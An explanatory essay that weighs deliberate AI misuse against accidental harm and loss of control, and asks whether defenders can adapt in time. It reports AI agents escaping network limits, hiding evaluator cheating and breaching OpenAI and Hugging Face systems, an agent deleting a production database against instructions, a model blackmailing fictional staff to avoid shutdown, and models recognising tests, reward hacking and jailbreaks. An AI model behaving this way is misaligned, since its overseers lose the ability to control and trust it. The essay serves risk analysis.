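# AI misuse or loss of control: which is the bigger threat, and can defenders keep pace with attackers?

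## The two threats and what "bigger" means

Artificial intelligence can cause serious harm in two ways. People can use it to hurt others on purpose, for example to break into computer networks, run frauds or plan attacks with biological weapons. AI systems can also do damage that nobody asked for, and researchers worry most that people will no longer be able to direct or stop them. Governments, AI companies and research funders have limited money and staff for both problems, and they disagree about which deserves more. They disagree partly about facts and partly because "accident", "loss of control" and "bigger threat" can each mean several things.

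### The terms

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, against the developer's wishes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is a Google DeepMind paper on AI that matches highly skilled people at most non-physical work. It gives the example of a hacker who gets an AI system's help to attack critical infrastructure. When an army builds a system to kill and it kills, that is not misuse in this sense, because the developer intended the harm. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of society-wide risks from AI, puts such cases in a separate class, "state weaponization".

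An accident is harm that an AI system causes without its developer or user intending it. An agent is an AI system that takes many actions on a computer by itself to finish a task. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that runs a power grid. It has no information that one transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a power cut.

Misalignment is an AI system pursuing something other than what its developers or users want. It can cause harm, but doesn't always. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from "mistakes" by whether the system knew it was acting against the developer's intent, though they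 admit to a very broad idea of what "knowing" means for a machine. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws the same distinction. Harm from either counts as an accident here, because neither the developer nor the user intended it.

Loss of control means AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. For example, a system might copy itself onto computers its developers cannot reach and keep running after they try to shut it down.

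Structural risk is harm that arises from competition, incentives or institutions around AI, with no single culprit or malfunction. For example, AI could make missiles and submarines much easier to track. A state that then feared losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack would have a reason to strike first in a crisis, even if every AI system worked as designed and nobody misused one.

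### From ordinary errors to loss of control

The power cut and the system that nobody can shut down are both accidents. Bengio and colleagues classify both as malfunctions but discuss them in separate sections, on reliability and loss of control. They also distinguish active loss of control, in which systems undermine the people overseeing them, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. The passive kind is hard to distinguish from structural risk.

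Loss of control comes in degrees too. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, went through 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They sorted these by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and proposed three degrees:

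| Degree | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain, costing less than about $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction |

The dollar figure comes from a threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies used in 2011 to mark a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues used one cost estimate per scenario for both severity and persistence, so their chart in practice ranks the scenarios by cost. The degrees still help sort out a dispute over definitions. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition in the *International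 AI Safety Report* requires that there be no clear path back to control. Stix and colleagues test both definitions on a real event, in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The event fits the European definition but not the report's, because people regained control easily.

The best-known case of 2026 is ambiguous in the same way. Between May and July, according to the UN panel's summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions, tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific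 Panel on AI, 2026) reported that the three conditions researchers had warned of were all present: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. In February, Bengio and colleagues had listed much the same conditions and judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. The two assessments differ partly because of new evidence and partly because the panel defines loss of control more broadly, counting any case in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

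Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that the economist Samuel Hammond distinguishes an AI that misbehaves, as in this case, from a true "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. Someone who says that loss of control has already happened may therefore agree on every fact with someone who says it never has. Breaches that people can still end are best called "loss-of-control incidents", with "loss of control" reserved for the case with no clear way back.

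How a person defines "accident" changes what misuse is compared with. Misuse looks like a graver source of disaster than ordinary errors. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because testing and other standard engineering practices already work well where there is no adversary. Misuse also has a longer record of victims than small loss-of-control incidents. The record is little help in comparing misuse with strict loss of control, because that outcome could happen only once.

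### Misuse, accident and structure

The split between misuse and accident was already standard when Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued for a third category in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They thought both labels direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes. People thinking about misuse look for a malicious person and ask how to change that person's motives or access, while people thinking about accidents look for an engineer who could have been more patient, competent or careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. They also gave the example of European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as intended, but on one prominent though contested reading, their interlocking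 timetables forced states into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to bring on the war.

Structure also shapes events that look like accidents. In early 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

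A widely discussed forum post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, takes the complaint further. ("X-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss.) The post argues that most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. In its view, calling a disaster an accident excuses developers who should have known better, and calling it misuse suggests malice, though almost nobody wants to destroy the world. It sees the main problem as people's willingness to accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large personal gain. The dichotomy has no category for such negligence. *TASRA* includes one, "willful indifference", for creators who knowingly let harm happen as a side effect of seeking profit or influence. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety in AI, adds more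 omissions: casual abuse, deployment in unsuitable settings, and the actions of well-meaning developers.

Several people who replied to the post did not accept that "accident" means blameless. One pointed out that the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty of blame, and another that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. This disagreement is only about the meaning of a word. A more substantial reply was that newcomers tend to assume that somebody must have wanted any AI catastrophe, so people need a way to talk about one that nobody wanted. The post's author later clarified that they were mainly objecting to treating the two terms as a dichotomy, which leaves room for both terms alongside a third.

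The division also has a practical use, because it helps people choose a remedy. Shah and colleagues group risks for this purpose, and say that their groups overlap and are not exhaustive. Against misuse, they would restrict access to dangerous capabilities, monitor users and protect the model from theft. Those measures do little about a misaligned model, for which they propose better oversight during training and, in case that fails, security that treats the model as an untrusted insider. Structural risks call for new norms and institutions, which a single developer can hardly supply. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly matches intentional harm with customer checks and the disruption of malicious users, and unintentional harm with accountability and the analysis of failures. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) observes that criminal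 liability is fairly clear when people build agents to commit crimes, but much less clear when harm emerges from interactions between agents with benign designs. The right response also varies within loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends something like a circuit breaker when automated systems interact too fast for human oversight, and escalating measures against a system that is resisting control.

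The practical defence holds, provided that someone traces the causes far enough back before using the label to choose a remedy. Anyone who filed the Uber crash under "accident" and looked no further would have paid for better vision software, even though the car had already detected the victim.

### A case that fits both classes

Suppose an operator tells an agent to spread itself across as many computers as it can, just to see what happens, and then cannot stop it. The operator set a harmful goal on purpose and against the developer's wishes, so this is misuse. Neither the operator nor the developer foresaw or wanted the resulting damage, so most of the harm is accidental. If nobody else can stop the agent either, it is also loss of control. Bengio and colleagues note that a system could undermine human control because someone instructs it to.

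A milder version has already occurred. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a man who asked his agent to move him up the waitlist at a gym. The agent found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. The man had asked for an advantage over other people, but he apparently hadn't asked the agent to remove anyone.

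There are two sensible ways to handle such cases. One person who replied to the forum post would classify them by outcome, so a would-be dictator whose AI slips out of his control belongs with the accidents, because his aims no longer matter. Shah and colleagues would instead apply the remedies for both misuse and loss of control. This seems the better rule for prevention, since either a refusal by the model or a reliable off switch would have stopped the bored operator, but it doesn't help with adding up totals, which are therefore imprecise. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which classifies risks from many published lists by who causes them and whether they do so on purpose, found that malicious use was consistently attributed to humans acting intentionally. Entries on overreliance, loss of human autonomy and governance failures varied in whether the cause was a human or an AI system, and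 in whether the harm was intended.

### Four meanings of "bigger"

Measured by harm done so far, misuse is well ahead of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues call scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent well documented, though nobody has systematic data on how common or severe they are. Scientific American reported that the disclosed damage from the Hugging Face breach was modest, with the intruder reaching several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. Misuse is harder to compare with accidents of every kind, because few people keep count of everyday errors.

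Expected harm over the next few years is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, AI-assisted fraud costs $10 billion every year, and a loss-of-control disaster costing $5 trillion has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected yearly costs are $10 billion and $5 billion, so fraud is the bigger threat. If the disaster's yearly chance is one in 200 instead, its expected cost is $25 billion and it becomes the bigger threat. Because such a disaster has never happened, researchers can't use past events to determine which of the two probabilities is closer to the truth.

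Some people care mainly about the chance of an irreversible catastrophe and give little weight to steady annual losses, however large. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours acknowledges in *'Warning shots' for AI* that the incidents of 2026 did no significant damage. It still ranks loss of control as the world's most pressing problem, as it has since 2016, partly because the result could be permanent human disempowerment. Misuse can also do irreversible harm, for example through an engineered pandemic or a dictatorship that relies on AI its rulers fully control.

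Finally, a funder with another million dollars, or a researcher choosing a career, needs to know how much harm their additional money or work would prevent. That depends on the size of the threat, how much others already spend on it, and whether the available ways to reduce it would work. The resulting ranking can differ greatly from a ranking by size. For example, Shah and colleagues call structural risks a much bigger category than the others, but leave them out of their paper because a developer can do less about them.

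### Attack, defence and adaptation

All four comparisons depend on how the people under threat respond. The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with preventing or absorbing the attack. It can differ between software, biology and fraud, and can shift as both sides adopt new tools. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted in 2019 that many analysts expected AI to strengthen attackers more than defenders in cyber operations. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues still called this uncertain.

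Those who think misuse is manageable argue that when AI makes an attack easier, software makers, banks, health agencies and others change their defences. This adaptation, which often uses AI too, reduces the harm the new capability causes. They think the danger stays manageable as long as most targets have their defences in place before most attackers have the capability.

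## Arguments for putting one threat first

People who rank the two threats mostly disagree about which kind of adversary is worse. Hostile people already exist, whereas nobody has yet had to fight an AI system that set out to overpower humanity. But such a system could be much harder to stop than any terrorist or dictator.

### The case for misuse

In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Franzen (2026) worries less about AI killing all of humanity than about some people using it to oppress, hurt and kill others. This ranking doesn't depend on any theory about machines' goals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) begins its discussion of malicious use with Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. The cult wanted to end the world but lacked the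 means.

AI could give more people the ability to cause large-scale destruction. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that such destruction takes both a motive and the ability to act on it. He thinks the two seldom occur in the same person, since someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. Rare exceptions include Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. Amodei fears that AI will give the "disturbed loner" the skills of a virologist.

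Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They expect AI assistance to multiply that number, and they treat the risk of an engineered pandemic as proportional to it. If Amodei is right about motives, the newcomers would have less to lose than the 30,000 do, so the risk would grow faster than the number of people.

Attackers also look for weak points and can keep trying until something works, whereas a random fault may never occur where a system is weakest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) observe in *Misalignment or misuse?* that AI companies have tried extensively to prevent misuse of their models and that none has fully succeeded. Users keep finding "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Anyone who can retrain a model can also remove its safeguards cheaply.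 Hendrycks and colleagues stress that when many people have access, just one of them can cause a disaster.

Amodei worries substantially more about governments and other powerful organisations using AI to seize or keep power than about misuse by loners. Today's autocrats need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse, whereas AI systems might not. Amodei's category is wider than misuse as defined earlier because it includes governments and companies that build the systems themselves.

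### Motives and barriers

Very few people want to kill at random on a large scale. Amodei thinks a version of this point is the best objection to the case for worrying about misuse, and that people rarely raise it. Most individual attackers are disturbed, and a biological attack may not appeal to them because it could infect them, is hard to aim at particular people, and might take months of patient work even with an AI system's guidance.

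Amodei replies that motives can change and that ideologically driven terrorists do work patiently for a long time, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major attack over millions of people and a few years. His reply answers the objection better for organised groups than for loners. If few loners are patient, giving them all expert advice would create fewer new attackers than people newly able to attack.

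Attackers also need more than skill. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that biological weapons require laboratory experience and equipment that most would-be attackers can't get. They cite two studies from 2024 in which people with a language model did not plan biological attacks significantly better than people with only the internet. Later models seem to provide more uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the other tools they have. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested substantial uplift in several relevant areas, perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success. How much that matters depends on the likelihood of success without AI. If it was 1 in 10,000, an attacker would still almost always fail after it tripled.

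Fraud and computer intrusion need no laboratory, so AI can increase them sooner than attacks that do, but they are also much less likely to kill people. The case for putting misuse first is therefore most certain for frequent, survivable attacks, and it depends more on forecasts for attacks that could each kill millions.

### The case for loss of control

A terrorist group has to find, train and trust recruits, while an AI system can run in many places at once. Amodei asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", because the hardware used to train a powerful model could later run millions of copies of it. The copies could work separately or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

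Amodei doubts that other AI systems would keep such a population in check the way people do with one another. AI companies use similar training methods, and many systems may derive from a few underlying models, so they could fail in the same way at the same time. A defender built on the same model as the attacker could share the attacker's faults.

The threat of punishment also gives the virologist, who has a career and a family to lose, reasons to obey the law. An AI system lacks those reasons, and developers can threaten it only with shutdown or retraining, which may backfire. Amodei describes a laboratory experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude learned that it would be shut down and sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from other major developers often did the same.

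Developers have powers over AI systems that police lack over criminals. They can test a model thousands of times, examine its internal activity and delete it. SE Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, adds that today's systems need electricity, hardware and human maintenance around the clock, so people can unplug them. On this view, the systems that caused trouble in 2026 did so because somebody forgot to turn them off or wasn't watching, and they need the kind of supervision that airlines and power plants already get.

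Supervision works only if supervisors can trust their tools, which may themselves contain a misaligned system. By June 2026, when Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. A misaligned model could therefore be writing part of the software that monitors it. Tests before release are not fully reliable either. Amodei reports in *The Adolescence of Technology* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal activity so that it took the situation to be real, it behaved worse.

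Loss of control also doesn't require a hostile person. The short answer to *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?* compares AI to fire, which can burn down a city even if the person who lit it meant to cook dinner. Preventing every malicious use would still leave the chance of a disaster started by a well-meaning user.

### Whether capable systems would form such aims

This matters little if AI systems never try to escape or overpower people. The usual reason to think they might is "instrumental convergence", the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal. A system trying to prove theorems and one trying to make money could both benefit from more computers, and both would do worse if someone switched them off.

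Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine two objections. The first, from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, is that extreme power may be no more useful than a moderate amount. Seizing power also takes effort and carries risk, and a system might achieve more by working directly on its task. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that takeover would involve little effort or risk for a sufficiently superior system. They distinguish a goal such as "have fun tonight", which has a natural end, from "maximize pleasure", for which more resources are always useful. They add that a system that can do many things at once could work on its task while gathering power. The first reply assumes a system far more capable than humans. For a system at roughly human level, a failed takeover would be a serious risk, so much of Sharadin's objection still holds.

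The second objection is that an advanced system may have no single goal to maximise. Training might instead produce a set of habits that different situations trigger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a generally intelligent system could plan, and that planning would reveal how power is useful. They add that habits can also lead to power-seeking, as they do in some people. They concede that systems with such habits, or with limited goals, may be less drawn to extreme power-seeking.

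In a related criticism, Amodei thinks the standard argument has a hidden assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Anthropic's researchers have found that models are messier and pick up a range of humanlike personalities from human writing. One response in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a forum discussion of his essay, is that single-mindedness is a carefully argued conclusion about very advanced AI, not a hidden assumption. Observations of present models can't settle that dispute, because the conclusion is about systems that nobody has built.

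Amodei takes the risk of misalignment seriously because training already produces strange behaviour that nobody planned, though he rejects the claim that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or draw an extreme conclusion from something it read about morality. If even a few such behaviours were persistent and destructive, a capable model could do great harm without any general drive for power.

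The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face gives some support to both sides. Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, quotes Oli Buckley, a professor at Loughborough University, who said that the models had not developed their own agenda but had pursued an objective further than their operators anticipated. That counts against the idea that the models rebelled, but it also means that an assigned goal was enough to lead AI agents into another company's systems, so a lack of hostile aims is less reassuring than it sounds.

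Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the argument from instrumental convergence credible but say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence. They also offer an analogy that doesn't rely on that argument. People would be alarmed if superintelligent aliens with the power to enslave humanity were about to arrive, even without a good theory of what the aliens wanted. The analogy exaggerates human ignorance, since developers choose an AI system's training and can study the results, but how much it does so depends on how well those methods work.

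### Harm that nobody notices

In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier considers an unintended harm more dangerous than a deliberate one, without assuming that AI will seek power. He uses "hacking" broadly, to include finding loopholes in tax codes and financial regulations as well as in software. Someone could tell an AI system to hack a set of rules, or the system could do so on its own while carrying out an ordinary task. Schneier thinks both are dangerous, but that the second is worse because people might never know it had happened.

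The mechanism is reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on a task by a route its designers did not intend. In one of Schneier's examples, a researcher tried to teach a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back. A more serious example is based on Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests. The cheat went undetected for years, until 2015. Schneier suggests that an AI system told to maximise engine performance while passing the tests might find the same trick. Its programmers would see good results and have no reason to look further.

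Deliberate attacks can stay hidden too. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), discusses a campaign in which Chinese attackers used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic caught it only because the attackers were using its platform, where its staff watch for abuse. Attackers could avoid such monitoring by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and change, on their own machines.

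Schneier's distinction still holds in a weaker form. At least one person knows about a deliberate attack, and that person may boast, quarrel with an accomplice or get caught spending the money. An unintended hack can happen without anyone knowing, so the public record is a poor guide to how common such hacks are. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) lists three cases from 2026 in which AI finished a task against its controllers' intentions, including an agent that deleted a company's database and all its backups, but it could only list cases that people had noticed.

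A harm that goes unnoticed may also be small. A hidden tax loophole might cost a government a little every year, while a conspicuous attack might shut down a hospital. Schneier gives a good reason to expect unintended harms to last longer and to be undercounted. To conclude that they are worse overall, one would also need to know how much damage they do while they last.

### Expected harm as a product

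These arguments are easier to compare as parts of one calculation. Each threat's expected yearly harm is roughly the number of opportunities multiplied by the chance of harmful intent or behaviour, the chance of sufficient capability, the chance that defences fail, and the resulting damage. All the numbers below are invented.

| Factor | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities in a year | 100 million people with access | 1,000 deployments of advanced systems |
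| Harmful intent or behaviour | 1 person in 1 million tries to cause mass harm | 1 system in 10,000 tries to escape human control |
| Capability | AI makes 1 in 10 of them able to do it | 1 in 100 of them is able to do it |
| Defences fail | 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 100 |
| Damage | 1,000 deaths | 100 million deaths |
| Expected deaths in a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the misuse case, 100 people try, 10 of them are able to do it, and one gets past the defences and kills 1,000 people. In the loss-of-control case, the first four factors multiply to a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, which, multiplied by 100 million deaths, also gives 1,000 expected deaths. By expected deaths, loss of control is therefore the bigger threat if its yearly chance is above 1 in 100,000, and misuse is bigger if the chance is below that.

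Past experience offers little guidance here, because decades without a disaster would be almost as likely if the annual risk were 1 in 1,000 as if it were 1 in 100,000. Some people close to the technology give far higher figures. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Spread evenly over the decade, 10% is about 1% a year, or around 1,000 times this threshold.

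The threshold rises if misuse can also be catastrophic. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills 100 million people. That adds 100,000 expected deaths a year to misuse, and loss of control would then need a yearly chance of slightly more than 1 in 1,000 to overtake it. The answer therefore depends largely on whether the worst possible loss of control is compared with everyday misuse or with catastrophic misuse.

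Capability is a factor in both products, so better AI raises both threats. In the invented example, a tenfold increase in that factor raises each threat from 1,000 to 10,000 expected deaths. For misuse, the factor is the probability that someone who attempts mass harm is able to do it, and the tenfold increase brings it to its maximum of one. Further progress then raises the factor only for loss of control. Another tenfold increase would bring loss of control to 100,000 expected deaths and leave misuse at 10,000. In reality, the damage from each attack could also keep growing, so misuse might not level off.

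Simple multiplication also assumes that the 1,000 deployments are independent risks. If they all run copies of one model, they may be either all safe or all misaligned, in which case the chance that at least one is misaligned falls from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000. But if the model is misaligned, all its copies might act together, and AI defenders based on it would fail too, making a disaster harder to stop.

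### When reducing one threat increases the other

Making an AI system obey its user reduces the risk of losing control of it, but can also make it more useful to someone who wants to do harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss this tradeoff for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI much better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned AGI might take over, but a would-be dictator could do little with it if it ignored instructions. An aligned AGI would give whoever controlled it enough power to dominate everyone else.

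Aligning an AI system does not necessarily increase the risk of misuse, because the effect depends on whose goals the system serves. If developers could align an AGI with the interests of everyone affected, it would not help one group to subjugate another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still think a tradeoff between the risks of misalignment and misuse is likely in practice. In a common training method, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. This can make a model refuse dangerous requests, but someone else with access to the model can use the same method to train it to comply. The researchers who developed constitutional AI, in which a model supplies the ratings, acknowledge that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

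Some safety goals have a similar drawback. A "corrigible" system lets people correct its goals, which is useful if the goals are wrong, but people who want to misuse the system might change them too. An AGI that firmly pursued a goal of resisting misuse might succeed, whereas a passive tool can't resist it. Making systems less independent therefore reduces the risk from misalignment but may increase the risk from misuse.

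Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung base much of their case on how hard it would be to misuse an AI system with no alignment at all. That comparison probably overstates how much safety research increases the risk of misuse. Companies would work on making models follow instructions even without safety research, because customers don't pay for a model that ignores them. The added risk is most worrying when research makes powerful systems easier to steer without making them any better at refusing harmful requests.

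Many measures don't require choosing between the two threats. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list outside risk assessments, checks on customers' identity, clearer liability and less competitive racing. Technical work to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone feeds it manipulative inputs also seems to help against misuse without directly raising the other risk. Publishing a powerful model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is a harder case. It lets more people misuse the model and makes safe deployment harder to ensure, but it also helps independent safety researchers and keeps power less concentrated. People who agree on every number in the table but rank the threats differently could still support the same measures from the first group. Their ranking matters when they decide whether to publish the weights.

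### One problem or two

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a talk based on research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and loss of control. Ngo argues that misusing an AI agent will mostly mean telling it to do something harmful by itself. After that first instruction, the events could look the same as if the agent had started on its own.

Much of the technical work on the two threats also overlaps. Monitoring an AI system's behaviour requires many of the same tools as monitoring its users. A deceptively aligned model, which behaves well until it switches to a different policy, resembles a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that someone has planted. In both cases, researchers need to find the rare inputs that would set off the bad behaviour. When one AI system sends another a message that leads it to misbehave, the fault is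 similar to a person jailbreaking it.

Ngo argues that who poses a threat matters more to governments than whether it is labelled misuse or loss of control. If terrorists are the main biological threat, restricting open-weight models looks sensible. But states have built most of the worst biological weapons, and they would have capable AI whatever the rules on open models. Against states, wider access might help defenders more than restrictions would. Ngo therefore suggests thinking about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately. Outsiders often wouldn't need to know which members were in charge.

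That works well for monitoring and for securing computers, but less well for the remedies that differ between misuse and misalignment. A model that refuses harmful requests could stop a coalition led by humans, but not one led by an AI system, and arresting the system's human helpers may not end the threat.

### Amodei's 2026 essays

Amodei also declines to name one bigger threat in his 2026 essays, but he keeps the threats separate. *The Adolescence of Technology* covers AI systems acting on their own, misuse for destruction and misuse for seizing power, along with economic disruption and indirect effects. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that cyber risks were already present, biological risks might soon follow, and serious risks from AI autonomy might not be far behind. He proposed mandatory outside testing of models for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss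 of control and automated research that could accelerate the others. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed.

Amodei changed his view of slowing down during the year. In January he called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because other companies or authoritarian states would continue. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, also links his change of view to the July breach. Amodei warned that a more capable version of the agents behind the breach could seize computers across the internet within 6 to 12 months.

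Amodei wants to hold back the factor in the product that both threats share while people improve the others. In November, he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risks depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do. Safeguards affect whether criminals can misuse a model, and careful training affects whether people lose control of it. He therefore objects to treating the chance of disaster as fixed, like the odds on a roll of dice. The invented probabilities in the table hold only for a given set of precautions.

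A slowdown could still reduce the risk of losing control of AI while increasing the risk of misuse. If only cautious developers slow down, they have more time to make their own systems safe, but a government that wants AI for repression may catch up. Amodei acknowledged this tension in January and proposed denying autocracies advanced chips so that democracies could build more carefully.

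## Why defences might catch up, and what that requires

Slowing AI down reduces misuse only if people use the extra time to improve their defences. Some researchers expect defences to improve with or without a slowdown, because societies have adapted to dangerous technologies before. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of British roads, where collisions with pedestrians rose and later fell. Pedestrians became more careful, but speed limits and safety campaigns also helped.

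### The adaptation argument

The argument that misuse is manageable has four premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities appear gradually, so defenders can see them coming.
2. The first harms are visible enough to learn from and small enough to survive.
3. Defenders get the same AI tools as attackers and benefit at least as much from them.
4. Governments, companies and other institutions have the means and the motive to act.

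Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. They divide it into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write personalised emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away their passwords. The company can respond in all three ways without controlling the AI model. It can avoid some attacks by making its employees' contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep some false documents on its servers, so that stolen files are less useful.

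Controlling the spread of models gets harder as they become cheaper to train. According to Bernardi and colleagues, the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes the frontier, which stays expensive, from any fixed level of capability, which quickly becomes cheap. The ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed level, and governments would have to watch more and more people to keep it out of reach forever. Toner would rather use the period before a capability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare. Her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and helping infrastructure operators improve their security.

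*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, adds that a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email, for example, could be used for marketing or fraud. The best protections are therefore often the ones that already work against human fraudsters, such as email filters, safer browsers and staff training. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to help defenders find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers find them.

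These writers disagree about limiting access to powerful AI to gain time. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor told policymakers to reject such limits, known as "nonproliferation", because they are hard to enforce and leave many products dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses. Toner supports short delays. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. The remaining dispute is mostly about how long a delay can last and how much it would restrict freedom.

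### Gradual progress and slow institutions

Shah and colleagues assume that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, and scores on broad tests support this assumption. On narrow tasks, models have sometimes improved suddenly, but usually by less than 50 percentage points. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which scores rose from chance level to above 90%, and the two they describe each involved roughly ten times as much computing power for training as before.

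That is good evidence that progress is gradual for a given amount of effort, but defenders need it to be gradual from month to month. As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, effort could rise steeply if AI systems take over AI research. Capabilities could then jump within a short time. They also describe how capabilities could jump after release, if someone outside the developer discovers a technique that makes existing models much more capable. All users of those models would then have capabilities that nobody had tested for safety.

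Even steady progress in AI can be too fast for institutions to keep up with. Shah and colleagues note that defensive institutions took time to adapt to the misuse of earlier technologies, and that AI disturbs the equilibrium they reached. A bank's fraud controls may look adequate because they suit what criminals could do last year, but their success so far is weak evidence that the bank can redesign them as quickly as criminals change their methods.

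Attackers can also adopt AI faster than their targets. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. But in their 2026 essay they note that an attacker can skip these steps. A hospital may have to test a new security tool, buy it and train its staff to use it, while a criminal can start using a model the day it comes out.

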